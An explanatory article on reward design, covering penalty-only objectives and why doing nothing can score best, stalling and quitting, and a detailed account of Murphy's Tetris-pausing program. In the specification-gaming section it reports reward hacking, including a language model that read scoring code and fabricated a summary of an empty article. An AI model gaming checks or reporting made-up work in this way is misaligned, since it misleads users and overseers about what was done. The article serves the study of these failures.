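# Negative and positive objectives for AI agents: why avoiding errors can mean doing nothing, and how to specify success

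## Rewards, penalties and goal states

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a score for what it does. The rule that sets the score is the agent's objective. A designer can write that rule negatively, as a list of errors to avoid, or positively, as a result to bring about. A well-known weakness of using only a negative objective is that doing nothing can be optimal. If an agent loses points only for errors, its best possible score is zero. If doing nothing is never an error, an agent that does nothing gets that score, so no policy (rule for choosing actions) can do better.

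In *RLVP*, a paper on training agents that place phone calls and resolve support tickets, Li and Shi (2026) write of a penalty used alone that "its optimal policy is to do nothing". They call it the "inaction trap" when an agent in training drifts into avoiding penalties by no longer attempting the task.

The claim holds only if doing nothing avoids errors, and often it doesn't. In a standard exercise, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it, and loses a point when the pole falls. This objective gives no reward for success, but doing nothing is still a poor policy because the pole soon falls if the agent never pushes the cart.

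### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from scores. A robot that carries parcels around an office building is enough to explain them. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* includes such a robot among its examples, and section 1.6, *Prototypical Applications*, says the robot should be "useful as well as safe".

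The robot is the agent. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, including where the robot is, which parcels it is carrying and where the other parcels are. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving to the next room, picking up a parcel or waiting. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Two examples are "take the nearest parcel to its addressee, then come back for another" and "stay in the charging bay".

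After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A penalty is a negative reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually weight this sum with a *discount factor*, a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. With a factor close to one, this afternoon's deliveries count for nearly as much as the next one, while a factor close to zero makes the agent consider little beyond the next step. Discounting also shrinks later penalties, so an agent can improve its return by delaying a penalty it cannot avoid.

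An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, say one working day for the robot. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which documents a widely used software library for training environments, separates termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as the goal. Truncation means that an outside time limit cuts the run short, partly to stop agents "wandering in circles forever". The learning algorithm should value the future at zero after termination, because no more rewards can follow, but after truncation it should still estimate the rewards that would have followed, a difference many programmers had missed.

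Suppose the robot's designer worries mainly about accidents, and subtracts a point for each collision, dropped parcel and entry into a private office. This is a *penalty-only objective*, which subtracts points for listed errors and gives none for achieving anything. The *null policy* is to take no action, or only an action that changes nothing. Researchers often write such an action as "noop", for "no operation". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses noops to work out what the world would have looked like had the agent stayed idle, and calls this the inaction baseline.

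If an objective only penalizes collisions and dropped parcels, a robot that follows the null policy and stays in its charging bay scores zero, the same as a robot that delivers every parcel flawlessly. Real deliveries carry some risk of a collision, so the parked robot has a higher expected score than one that makes deliveries.

A positive objective breaks the tie by naming a *goal state*, a condition of the world that counts as success. The textbook's section 3.2, *State Spaces*, defines the goal as a function that is true or false of each state, and the *goal test* checks whether it is true of a given state. For the delivery robot, a goal state may be any state in which certain parcels are at their destinations. Many states qualify, because the robot's own final position does not matter. The parked robot fails the test as long as any of those parcels is undelivered.

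However, the goal test can check only what the state includes. The textbook's version leaves out the battery level and whether a parcel is fragile or damaged, so a robot that damaged its parcels but delivered them to the right places would still pass.

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes this contrast in terms of achievement goals and maintenance goals. An achievement goal must be true in the final state, while a maintenance goal must be true in every state along the way. Maintenance goals often concern safety, as in "staying away from bad states". For an agent that delivers mail, "all parcels on the right desks" is an achievement goal and "never touch a person" is a maintenance goal, which the agent can meet without delivering anything.

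### Inaction, stalling and quitting

People use "does nothing" to describe three agent behaviours that have different causes: *inaction*, where the agent takes no effective action; *stalling*, where it acts so that nothing is ever decided; and *quitting*, where it ends the task early.

An agent penalized for errors can learn to do nothing useful. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes an agent trained to attack a simulated, undefended computer network. When the agent lost one point for each invalid action, it settled on reliably valid actions that earned nothing, and it never gained the rewards for moving through the network. It scored 0, compared with 283 without the penalty and 359 when invalid actions earned exactly zero.

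The objective also rewarded the attacker's progress through the network, so inaction was far from the best available policy, yet training still arrived at it. The central claim is about which policy scores best, but this case shows that a penalty can also keep a learner from finding a good policy, even when the objective rewards success.

An agent can stall while staying busy. If the delivery robot loses a point for handing a parcel to the wrong person, it might learn to drive around the building with the parcel and never hand it over. A well-known example of stalling is a program that paused Tetris when it was about to lose.

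*StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the strategy game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, describes a trained agent that stalled to avoid losing. Agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and a game ended in a tie after thirty minutes. None of them learned to win a single game, even against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings into the air and moving them out of range, which made it hard for the opponent to win in time. A win would have earned a higher reward than a tie, so stalling was the best policy this agent had found but not the best one under the objective.

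Quitting means ending the episode before the task is complete. If the delivery robot loses a point for every minute that a parcel is outstanding, and the working day ends when either the last parcel arrives or the battery is flat, the robot may lose fewer points by running down the battery than by delivering every parcel. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency termination bias. The paper concerns agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program estimates how expert-like each action is, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of that estimate. The estimate lies between zero and one, so the reward is never positive, and the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can, which may mean quitting if that is quicker than completing the task.

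Inaction, stalling and quitting call for different changes to an objective. A penalty for every passing minute discourages inaction and stalling, but it also makes quitting more attractive. A time limit cuts stalling short, but in StarCraft the guaranteed tie at thirty minutes made stalling worthwhile.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, because the learning algorithm had found a high-scoring solution, as it should.

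In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. This is also called "reward hacking", though some people keep that name for exploits learned during training. Every frontier language model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the scoring code, found that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary.

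The parked delivery robot passes the same two-part test because it earned a perfect score in a way nobody intended. The network attacker does not pass, because its idleness scored badly by the designers' own measure, which makes it a failure of training. An earlier catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks rather than merely suboptimal solutions, and staying in a charging bay may be too simple to count as a hack.

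### Negative objectives and negative numbers

A negative objective requires an agent to avoid something, and a positive objective requires it to bring something about. A designer can write either kind using only penalties or only bonuses, so the sign of the numbers doesn't determine which kind it is.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) discusses Koenig and Simmons's 1993 comparison of two ways to score the same task. The goal-reward version gives the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 on the way. The action-penalty version subtracts 1 for each step until the agent arrives. Although the second version has no positive rewards, the agent can stop the penalties only by reaching the goal, so both versions require the same thing of it.

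The agent may even learn better from the penalties, because they push it away from actions it has already tried and so make its exploration more directed. In a small world where the agent could move only left or right, the gap in value between the best and second-best actions was about 0.0024 under the goal reward and 0.0485 under the action penalty. The gap was twenty times as large under the penalty, which made it clearer which way to go.

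*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that two language models improved at mathematics problems when trained only on their wrong answers, each of which scored −1. One of them, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0 per cent of a set of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9 per cent when trained by a standard method that learns from both right and wrong answers.

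This result differs from Li and Shi's, in which a pure penalty drove task success to zero in every training run, because the two teams penalised different things. Li and Shi penalised particular bad moves, such as a destructive command, and an agent can avoid all of those by stopping. Zhu and colleagues penalised any response that was not correct, including a blank one. Their result also depended on the models' existing mathematical ability. Penalising a wrong answer shifts probability towards other answers the model was already likely to give, and for a model with no mathematical ability those would be no better.

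The same consideration explains why Li and Shi advise designers never to penalise an "unproductive step". If an idle agent receives no penalty, the easiest way for it to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. Their advice does not rule out the action penalty if that penalty keeps accumulating while the agent stands still and stops only when it reaches the goal, because doing nothing then incurs the largest total penalty.

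Bonuses can also encourage an agent to do nothing. If the delivery robot earned a point for every minute without a collision, its rewards would never be negative, but it would earn the most by staying in the charging bay. The designer would have restated the old penalty-only objective as a bonus.

The sign of the rewards does matter when the agent can end the run. If a task goes on for ever, adding the same amount to every reward raises every policy's return equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the run can end, and ending counts as zero, the same addition changes the value of continuing relative to ending. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected return. Termination is the worst possible outcome for this agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when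 they lie between −1 and 0. If every reward is strictly negative, the agent seeks termination.

Learning software can have this kind of bias built in, because many imitation-learning programs wrongly set the value of ending an episode to zero, whatever the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that test for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so a researcher who ran only the −1 task would mistake the bias for skill.

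## The program that paused Tetris

The most famous AI system to have escaped defeat by doing nothing is a program that paused Tetris just before the pieces reached the top of the screen. Tom Murphy VII, a programmer, built it as a hobby project to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console. He presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, but said the work was "100% real".

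Murphy's program searched for button presses that made numbers in the console's memory go up. He never told it to avoid losing, although people usually say that it paused for that reason, which makes it sound like an agent with a penalty-only objective.

### Working out what counts as winning

The system consists of two programs, learnfun and playfun. In the abstract of the talk *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy explains that learnfun watches a human play and "deduces what 'winning' is", while playfun looks for the button presses that win the most.

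Neither program uses the picture on the screen. The NES has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep important facts, such as the score or the number of lives, at fixed places in that memory. Learnfun looks for bytes that tend to rise during a short recording of a human playing. For Super Mario Bros., the recording was about 4,000 frames, or just over a minute. Murphy deliberately simplified the problem by assuming that winning always means some value goes up. This assumption failed in The Karate Kid, where the player wins by lowering the opponent's health.

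Even in Mario, a single byte is not enough to measure progress. The game stores the player's progress in two bytes, one for the world and one for the level within it. When the player advances from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1, the level byte falls from 4 to 1. Learnfun therefore compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words, which is called *lexicographic ordering*. It compares the worlds first, and compares the levels only if the worlds are equal, so (2, 1) counts as higher than (1, 4), and (1, 4) as higher than (1, 3).

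Learnfun builds such a list one byte at a time. It picks at random a byte that never falls during the recording and rises at least once. It then adds a second byte that passes the same test, counting only the moments when the first byte stayed the same. It continues until no remaining byte qualifies.

Even a good measure of progress can dip, for instance when Mario backs away from an obstacle. Learnfun therefore builds many orderings from different samples of the recording: 50 from the whole of it, three from each tenth, and others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. It then gives each ordering a weight. To do this it ranks all the distinct values that the ordering took during the recording, and expresses the value at any moment as a fraction of the way up that ranking. If VF stands for this fraction, the weight is

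weight = VF(last frame) − VF(first frame).

An ordering whose value rises from the bottom of its range to the top gets a weight close to 1. One whose value ends lower than it began gets a weight of 0, so it has no effect.

Many games also keep a counter that goes up by one every frame. A frame counter is close to ideal by this formula because it climbs steadily throughout the recording, but it would do so no matter what the player did.

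### Choosing which buttons to press

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save and restore the state of a game, so playfun can try some button presses, check how they change the memory, and go back. Murphy first had it test all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and keep the best. At most, Mario twitched in place, because one frame of input rarely affects progress by the next frame. Murphy then cut the human's recorded inputs into chunks of ten frames, each a sixth of a second long, and had the program choose among those, which made Mario move, though he avoided danger only by luck.

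The program was reacting too late. Once Mario is running towards an enemy or is halfway through a jump that is too short, no button press can save him. Even his death hardly changes the memory until the game puts him back at a checkpoint. Murphy therefore scored each state by what might follow it. The program played out several random continuations of 300 to 500 frames, or about five to eight seconds, and took the value of the worst one. Mario then jumped over Goombas, the game's basic walking enemies, but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits.

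A program designed only to avoid danger gains little by moving forward. Murphy points out that Mario can stay safe by waiting at the start of the level until the clock runs out. To fix this, he also scored states by their best futures, so that possible progress counted in a state's favour. His first version added the worst result from one set of random futures to the best result from another, and he reports that it worked "pretty well".

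He later dropped the worst case altogether, arguing that a bad continuation doesn't matter if the player knows a better one. The final version keeps a pool of 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames. The first ten frames of these futures are the main candidates for the next move. Playfun tries each candidate, runs all the futures from the resulting state, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start.

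Playfun uses the results to score both the candidates and the futures. A candidate's score is optimistic. It is based on the futures in which the objectives went up, and it is never negative. Playfun commits to the candidate with the highest score. A future's score is the sum of its results across all the candidates, including negative results. Playfun regularly discards the futures with the worst totals and replaces some of them with altered copies of the best future.

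This means bad futures do not count against a move, so a move that leads to disaster in most futures can still be chosen if the other futures are good enough. Bad outcomes matter indirectly, because futures that keep producing them drop out of the pool.

### The pause in Tetris and the other pauses

Murphy tuned the system on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it with the same settings on other games. On Tetris, it spent several seconds going in and out of the menus before starting a game, then stacked the pieces in a way he calls "worse than random" and never cleared a line. He suspects that placing a piece earned a few points, so the program did better in the short run by placing pieces quickly than by fitting them together. Its play became slightly more sensible as the screen filled, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. Just before the piece that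 would have finished the game, playfun paused, and it never resumed. Murphy commented that "the only winning move is not to play", quoting the film *WarGames*.

Murphy does not say exactly why the program paused Tetris, but he explains similar behaviour in other games. In Bubble Bobble, the human player has to press Start twice to begin, so Start was among the chunks of input that playfun could use. On its last life, playfun paused the game whenever its prospects looked poor. One pause lasted about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while playfun kept replacing its futures until it found a good one. It then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks a paused game probably looked like modest progress because the music cursor, a value that tracks the position in the soundtrack, kept advancing.

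The program could also stall without pausing. During development, the weight of the chunk "press no buttons" sometimes grew so large that every future consisted of waiting. Murphy again attributed this to frame counters and the music cursor, which rise while the player waits. He capped each chunk's weight and reserved part of the pool for completely random futures.

The same values contributed to a failure in the second level of Super Mario Bros. Mario would climb onto a ledge to collect four coins and then jump against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on this level and added a way for the program to revise its recent moves, which did not help. He then found that learnfun was calculating the weights incorrectly, giving credit to orderings that started high, including some that then fell. After he corrected this, Mario collected the coins and almost immediately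 jumped back down.

Rising counters may also explain the pause in Tetris, an inference supported by good evidence. Murphy's graph of the objectives learned for Tetris includes what appear to be frame counters, which rise smoothly throughout the recording. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a detailed analysis of the game's machine code, identifies a routine that adds one to a two-byte frame counter and reads the controller on every frame. A paused game must keep reading the controller to detect when the player presses Start again, so the counter almost certainly keeps rising during a pause. It would take about 18 minutes to reach its maximum and return to zero.

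However, the counter cannot fully explain the pause. The routine runs on every frame, even after the game is over, so a lost game would have earned the same credit from the counter as a paused one. Something else must have made losing look worse. The futures that ran past the end of the game may have returned to the menus or begun a new game, which would have reset values that had risen during play.

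In Bubble Bobble, waiting gave the program time to find a way out. In Tetris, the stack was already at the top and the program never resumed, perhaps because no sequence of buttons looked better than staying paused. Murphy, writing as Tom 7 (2013), tells users in *Learnfun & Playfun*, the notes published with his code, that pausing sometimes helps because the program can wait when all its futures are bad. If it pauses a lot, he adds, "it probably has no idea what it's doing".

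### How the story changed

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely used catalogue, describes the case in one line, as a program that "pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". An article about the list on the gaming website Kotaku, *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, describes the program as pausing "to prevent itself from ever losing". A post on the blog Exile Lifestyle goes further and describes a bot that somebody had "instructed to avoid losing".

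The first version is a fair description of what the pause achieved, but the last one describes an instruction that Murphy never gave. A forum thread about the program was titled *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, which is much closer to how it worked.

The program's behaviour in other games also counts against the popular account. After finishing the second level of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit of the third. Murphy believes this was the best future available, because going back one screen was only a small setback and the number of lives was not part of the objective. In Bubble Bobble the program wasted Bub's early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where he reappears. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists this separately as "Dying to Teleport". With 13 dots left, Pac-Man ran into the ghosts once none of his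 futures brought him near another dot.

Some cases fit the popular account better. Bub became careful on his last life, and the same list describes a hockey game in which playfun, about to lose, exploited a bug that removed an opposing player and forced a draw. A consistent explanation is that the program avoided defeat only when defeat lowered its numbers or kept them from rising.

Playfun found the pause by looking up to 13 seconds ahead in the game it was playing. Learnfun had already extracted objectives and chunks of input from one recording, and playfun adjusted the weights of the chunks and its pool of futures as it played. Some accounts also say the program *learned* to pause, which suggests reinforcement learning, but playfun did not improve a policy over many episodes.

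### What the case shows about penalties

The popular version would be a good example of a penalty-only objective if somebody had built it. If a program loses a point when a game of Tetris ends and gets nothing otherwise, pausing forever is optimal. The program needs the pause button because pausing stops the game from getting worse. If the program pressed nothing, the pieces would pile up, just as the unattended pole falls over in the cart exercise.

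Murphy's objective, by contrast, rewarded progress. Clearing lines would have raised the score while the counters kept rising, so a competent player would have done better than a program that paused. Like the StarCraft agent that moved its buildings out of reach, playfun stalled because it had found no better option.

The early experiments with Mario are closer to the argument about penalties. Scoring a state by its worst future made the program cautious, and Murphy saw that a program that was only cautious could just wait. He notes that Mario could avoid danger by waiting a long time at the start, but he does not report a run in which Mario did this. Even the worst-future score measured how far numbers had risen, so it was not a pure penalty either. Waiting also keeps Mario safe only until the clock runs out, when he loses a life.

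The Tetris pause is therefore weak evidence about penalty-only objectives. It is better evidence that rewards can also encourage stalling, as they did when the delivery robot received one for every minute without a collision.

The difference affects how a designer would fix it. A penalty-only objective needs some reward for achieving the task, but Murphy's program already had one. If rising counters were responsible, the more direct fix would be to stop counting bytes that go up by themselves. In his notes, Murphy suggests the simpler change of editing the recording so that Start appears in only one frame, at the beginning. He leaves users to decide whether that is cheating. The edit would make pauses much less likely, but the program could still wait by pressing nothing, as it did during development.

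## When doing nothing, or quitting early, scores best

A Tetris player that receives only penalties would pause the game forever. The same reasoning applies to a class of objectives, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Why doing nothing can be optimal

Call the rewards in a run r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and call the discount factor γ. The return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose that every possible reward is zero or less, and that the null policy always earns zero. Then G, as a sum of rewards, cannot be above zero in any run. A policy's *value* is its average return over all the runs it might lead to, so no policy has a value above zero. The null policy has a value of exactly zero, so it is optimal.

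This argument holds for penalties of any size and agents of any ability. Doubling every penalty lowers the score of every risky policy but leaves the null policy at zero. A more capable robot may find safer ways to deliver parcels, but none of them can score above zero. Whether training leads an agent to the null policy also depends on how the agent learns.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a software example. GenProg, which repairs programs by trying out altered versions of them, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repaired version always output an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has no items out of order.

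### Policies that tie with doing nothing

The proof shows that no policy beats the null policy, but others may equal it. Under a penalty-only objective, the best policies are exactly those with no risk of a listed error. They all score zero, and any policy with even a small chance of a penalty scores less.

A policy can also avoid a penalty by making errors that nothing detects. A hobbyist who goes by Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and set up rewards "to encourage speed and discourage hitting the bumper sensors". The vacuum learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*.

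The vacuum also earned a reward for speed, so this was not a penalty-only objective. Without that reward, standing still, driving carefully and reversing into the furniture would all have scored zero. The reward ruled out standing still, but it did not make careful driving score higher than reversing. It may even have favoured reversing, because the vacuum could not detect collisions in reverse and so had no need to slow down to avoid them.

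### When doing nothing has a cost

The proof fails if an idle agent can incur penalties, like the one-point loss for a fallen pole in the pole-balancing exercise. *Exercise Solutions*, a set of answers to textbook problems, calculates the return when later rewards count for less. If the pole falls after K more steps, the return is −γᴷ, where γ is the discount factor, so every extra step of balancing improves the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty shrinks to 0.82 for a fall after 20 steps and to less than 0.01 for a fall after 500. Without discounting, the return would be −1 whenever the pole fell, and the agent would gain nothing by delaying the fall.

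The same can happen less obviously to the delivery robot. Suppose its charging bay is in a busy corridor, and somebody walks into the parked robot on one day in a hundred. If each collision loses the robot 100 points, staying in the bay has an expected value of −1 per day. A robot with a penalty-only objective should then leave the bay if it can find somewhere safer, but it could choose an empty storeroom and still deliver no parcels.

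An agent that can't stand still may still avoid errors without going anywhere useful. *Problem and Setup*, a project log on a site for hobbyists, describes a robot that learned to steer while a separate controller kept its speed fixed. It received feedback only when it hit an obstacle. The robot first learned to drive in tight circles, the simplest way to avoid collisions while moving, and could continue forever if it had enough space. Its builder accepted that this was correct for the problem as stated but wanted different behavior, so he or she added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

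### How much risk a delivery is worth

The proof also fails if the agent can earn a positive reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, and loses 100 points for a collision, which also prevents the delivery. Staying in the bay is free. If R is the delivery reward, C is the cost of a collision and p is the probability of one, the value of setting out is

(1 − p)R − pC.

This is above zero only when

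p < R / (R + C).

With these numbers the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The robot should go if the risk is lower than that, and stay if it is higher.

| Collision risk | Value of going, with the delivery reward | Value of going, without it | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | −1 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | 0 |

At a 5 per cent risk of error, the delivery reward raises the expected score for acting from −5 to 4.5. Without that reward, acting with any risk of error scores worse on average than doing nothing.

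The threshold depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty. A designer who raises the collision penalty to 1,000, hoping to make the robot more careful, lowers the threshold to just under 1 per cent. If the robot can bring its risk below that by driving more carefully, it will do so, as the designer hoped. If its risk stays at 5 per cent however carefully it drives, it will stop making deliveries.

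A designer can also choose an acceptable collision risk, p, and calculate the delivery reward from it. The robot will go only when the risk is below p if the reward is R = Cp/(1 − p), where C is the collision penalty. For a limit of 1 per cent and a penalty of 100, a delivery should earn about one point.

Rewards set at round numbers can lead an agent to take surprising risks. Smart and Kaelbling (2002) give the example of a reinforcement-learning robot that earns 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. They say that, in theory, these rewards are all it needs to learn the optimal policy. But if a collision ends the run and the robot can only go or stay, that policy is to go whenever the chance of a crash is below 50 per cent, or slightly lower with discounting. The robot would therefore set off with a 45 per cent chance of a crash, which few owners would accept.

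A chatbot faces the same choice between acting and abstaining when a wrong answer costs more than no answer.

The designer can get the same behaviour from the delivery robot without any positive numbers. Suppose a delivery earns nothing, but the robot loses 10 points if the day ends with the parcel undelivered. Staying in the bay now scores −10. A collision scores −110, because the robot loses 100 for the collision and 10 for the undelivered parcel. With a 5 per cent risk of collision, setting out has an expected score of −5.5, which beats staying by 4.5 points, as before. Every reward is zero or less, but the proof no longer applies because an idle robot loses points.

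### Adding a constant to every reward

That change subtracted 10 from each possible result of the day, so it could not affect which choice was best. But when an agent receives a reward at every step, adding a constant to each reward leaves the best choice unchanged only in some tasks.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return to

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ).

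With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 10 to every reward raises every policy's value by 1,000, and subtracting 10 lowers it by 1,000. Because every policy's value changes by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Students work out this result in exercises such as TU Graz's *RL theory II*.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every run has the same fixed length, because every policy then receives the constant the same number of times. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* describes an agent that earns +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for running into the edge of its world and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives 0, −2 and −1. The agent can no longer earn a positive reward, but its best policy stays the same.

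If the length of a run depends on what the agent does, adding a constant c to every reward can change which policy is best. *RL Solutions Chap3*, another set of textbook answers, shows that without discounting, this adds cT to the total reward for a run of T steps. A positive c therefore favours long runs, and in the answer's example, the agent would rather stay in a maze than leave it. A negative c favours short runs. With discounting, the amount added is c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), whose size still grows with the length of the run.

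This happens because the agent stops receiving the constant when the run ends. A finished run is equivalent to an endless one in which every reward after the finish is zero. If the designer also added c to those zeros, every policy would again gain c/(1 − γ), and their ranking would stay the same.

### Quitting early and never finishing

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and earns 10 points at a goal 20 steps away. It can also give up immediately at a cost of 5 points. Ignoring discounting, the possible returns are:

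- finishing: 10 − 20 = −10
- quitting: −5

Quitting scores highest, even though the objective rewards success. Standing still scores lowest because the robot keeps losing points while it waits. Finishing the task scores higher than quitting only if the goal is fewer than 15 steps away, so the step penalty works as intended only when the goal is near.

Adding 1 to every step's reward removes the step penalty. Finishing then scores 10, while quitting still scores −5 because it takes no steps. This reverses the ranking, although adding the same constant in an endless task would make no difference.

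The designer could instead keep the step penalty and either make the reward for reaching the goal greater than 15 or penalize quitting by more than 10. Both thresholds depend on the distance to the goal. If the goal were 40 steps away, the reward would have to be greater than 35, so a reward that works in a small building may fail in a larger one.

Now suppose the robot earns 1 point per step instead of losing one, perhaps as a bonus for staying upright. The goal is still worth 10 points and 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot finishes, it collects 20 step bonuses, worth about 18.2 after discounting, and a goal reward worth about 8.3, for a total of about 26. If it drives in a loop and never finishes, it collects

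1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The goal is worth reaching only if it makes up for all the bonuses the robot would have earned by continuing. In this case it would have to be worth more than 99, however far away it was, and with a discount factor of 0.999, more than 999. The less an agent discounts the future, the more a step bonus encourages it to put off finishing.

### Measuring both biases in imitation learning

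Researchers studied both effects in the late 2010s in adversarial imitation learning, where a second program, the *discriminator*, estimates how expert-like each of the agent's actions is. The agent's reward depends on this estimate, D. One common reward formula, log D, produces the termination bias described earlier. Another, −log(1 − D), is never negative and produces *survival bias*, a tendency to keep the run going instead of completing the task.

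*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1, which earns almost nothing because the expert never does it. Once the discriminator is fully trained, the move from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.30 and the move to the goal about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing gets about 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first move twice.

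*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) includes a more general calculation. Suppose an ideal discriminator pays R for each expert action and nothing for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R. It can also make a wrong move, then a right one, and keep alternating, which earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

The loop is worth more than R, the value of finishing, whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618. Most designers use a factor close to one, and at 0.99 the loop is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

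The 2020 paper then tested several reward formulas in five small grid worlds. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door, a run ended only when the agent reached the goal or hit a time limit. In the other three, a run also ended if the agent failed by opening a door of the wrong colour, opening two doors in the wrong order, or stepping into lava. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

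| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Right colour | Right order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Never positive, discriminator not trained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In these tasks, survival bias led agents whose rewards were never negative to keep going until the time limit, and they hardly ever reached the goal. Termination bias was milder, and agents whose rewards were never positive still succeeded in most runs. This was probably because a trained discriminator penalised expert-like actions less than others, which partly offset the incentive to end the episode early.

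The untrained discriminator gave the same negative reward for every action, so the agent learned nothing from the expert and its only incentive was to end the episode quickly. In the empty room, where reaching the goal was the only way to end early, that was enough for a perfect score. With four coloured doors, the agent went to the nearest one. The paper's text gives the agent's success rate there as 25 per cent, the rate expected from chance, but its results table gives 38 per cent.

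Kostrikov and colleagues found the opposite case, in which a constant positive reward was useful. They tested an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls into a bad position. The agent received the same positive reward for every action and saw no expert demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score. It had learned to stay up because a longer run earned more reward. A researcher who saw only the score might have credited the imitation method with a skill that came from the reward being positive.

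A larger comparison supports this explanation. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The formula −log(1 − D), which had failed in the grid worlds, did well on all six, with normalised scores between 0.91 and 1.10. The formula log D scored close to zero on the four tasks in which a robot has to walk or hop and its run ends if it falls. It did well on the other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, in which the agent cannot end a run early. This fits the arithmetic, since the sign of the rewards should matter only when the agent can affect the length of the run.

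Wang presents the positive formula's success as conflicting with the 2018 results, but Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that it worked well in tasks that call for a survival bonus. The two papers mostly differ in the tasks they emphasise. Wang also found that a formula that gave a reward of at least 1 for every action, however unlike the expert's, failed on one walking task and did poorly on three other tasks. Wang suspects that it rewarded bad imitations too highly early in training.

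Researchers proposed two ways to remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues had the agent learn a reward for the time after a run ends, instead of setting that reward to zero by default. This helped a simulated robot arm learn from human demonstrations to reach for blocks and push them together, tasks at which the positive formula had failed completely. According to the 2020 paper, however, the method assigned the same learned value to finishing whether the agent had succeeded or failed. An agent trained with that paper's own version of the method opened the correct coloured door in only 26 per cent of runs.

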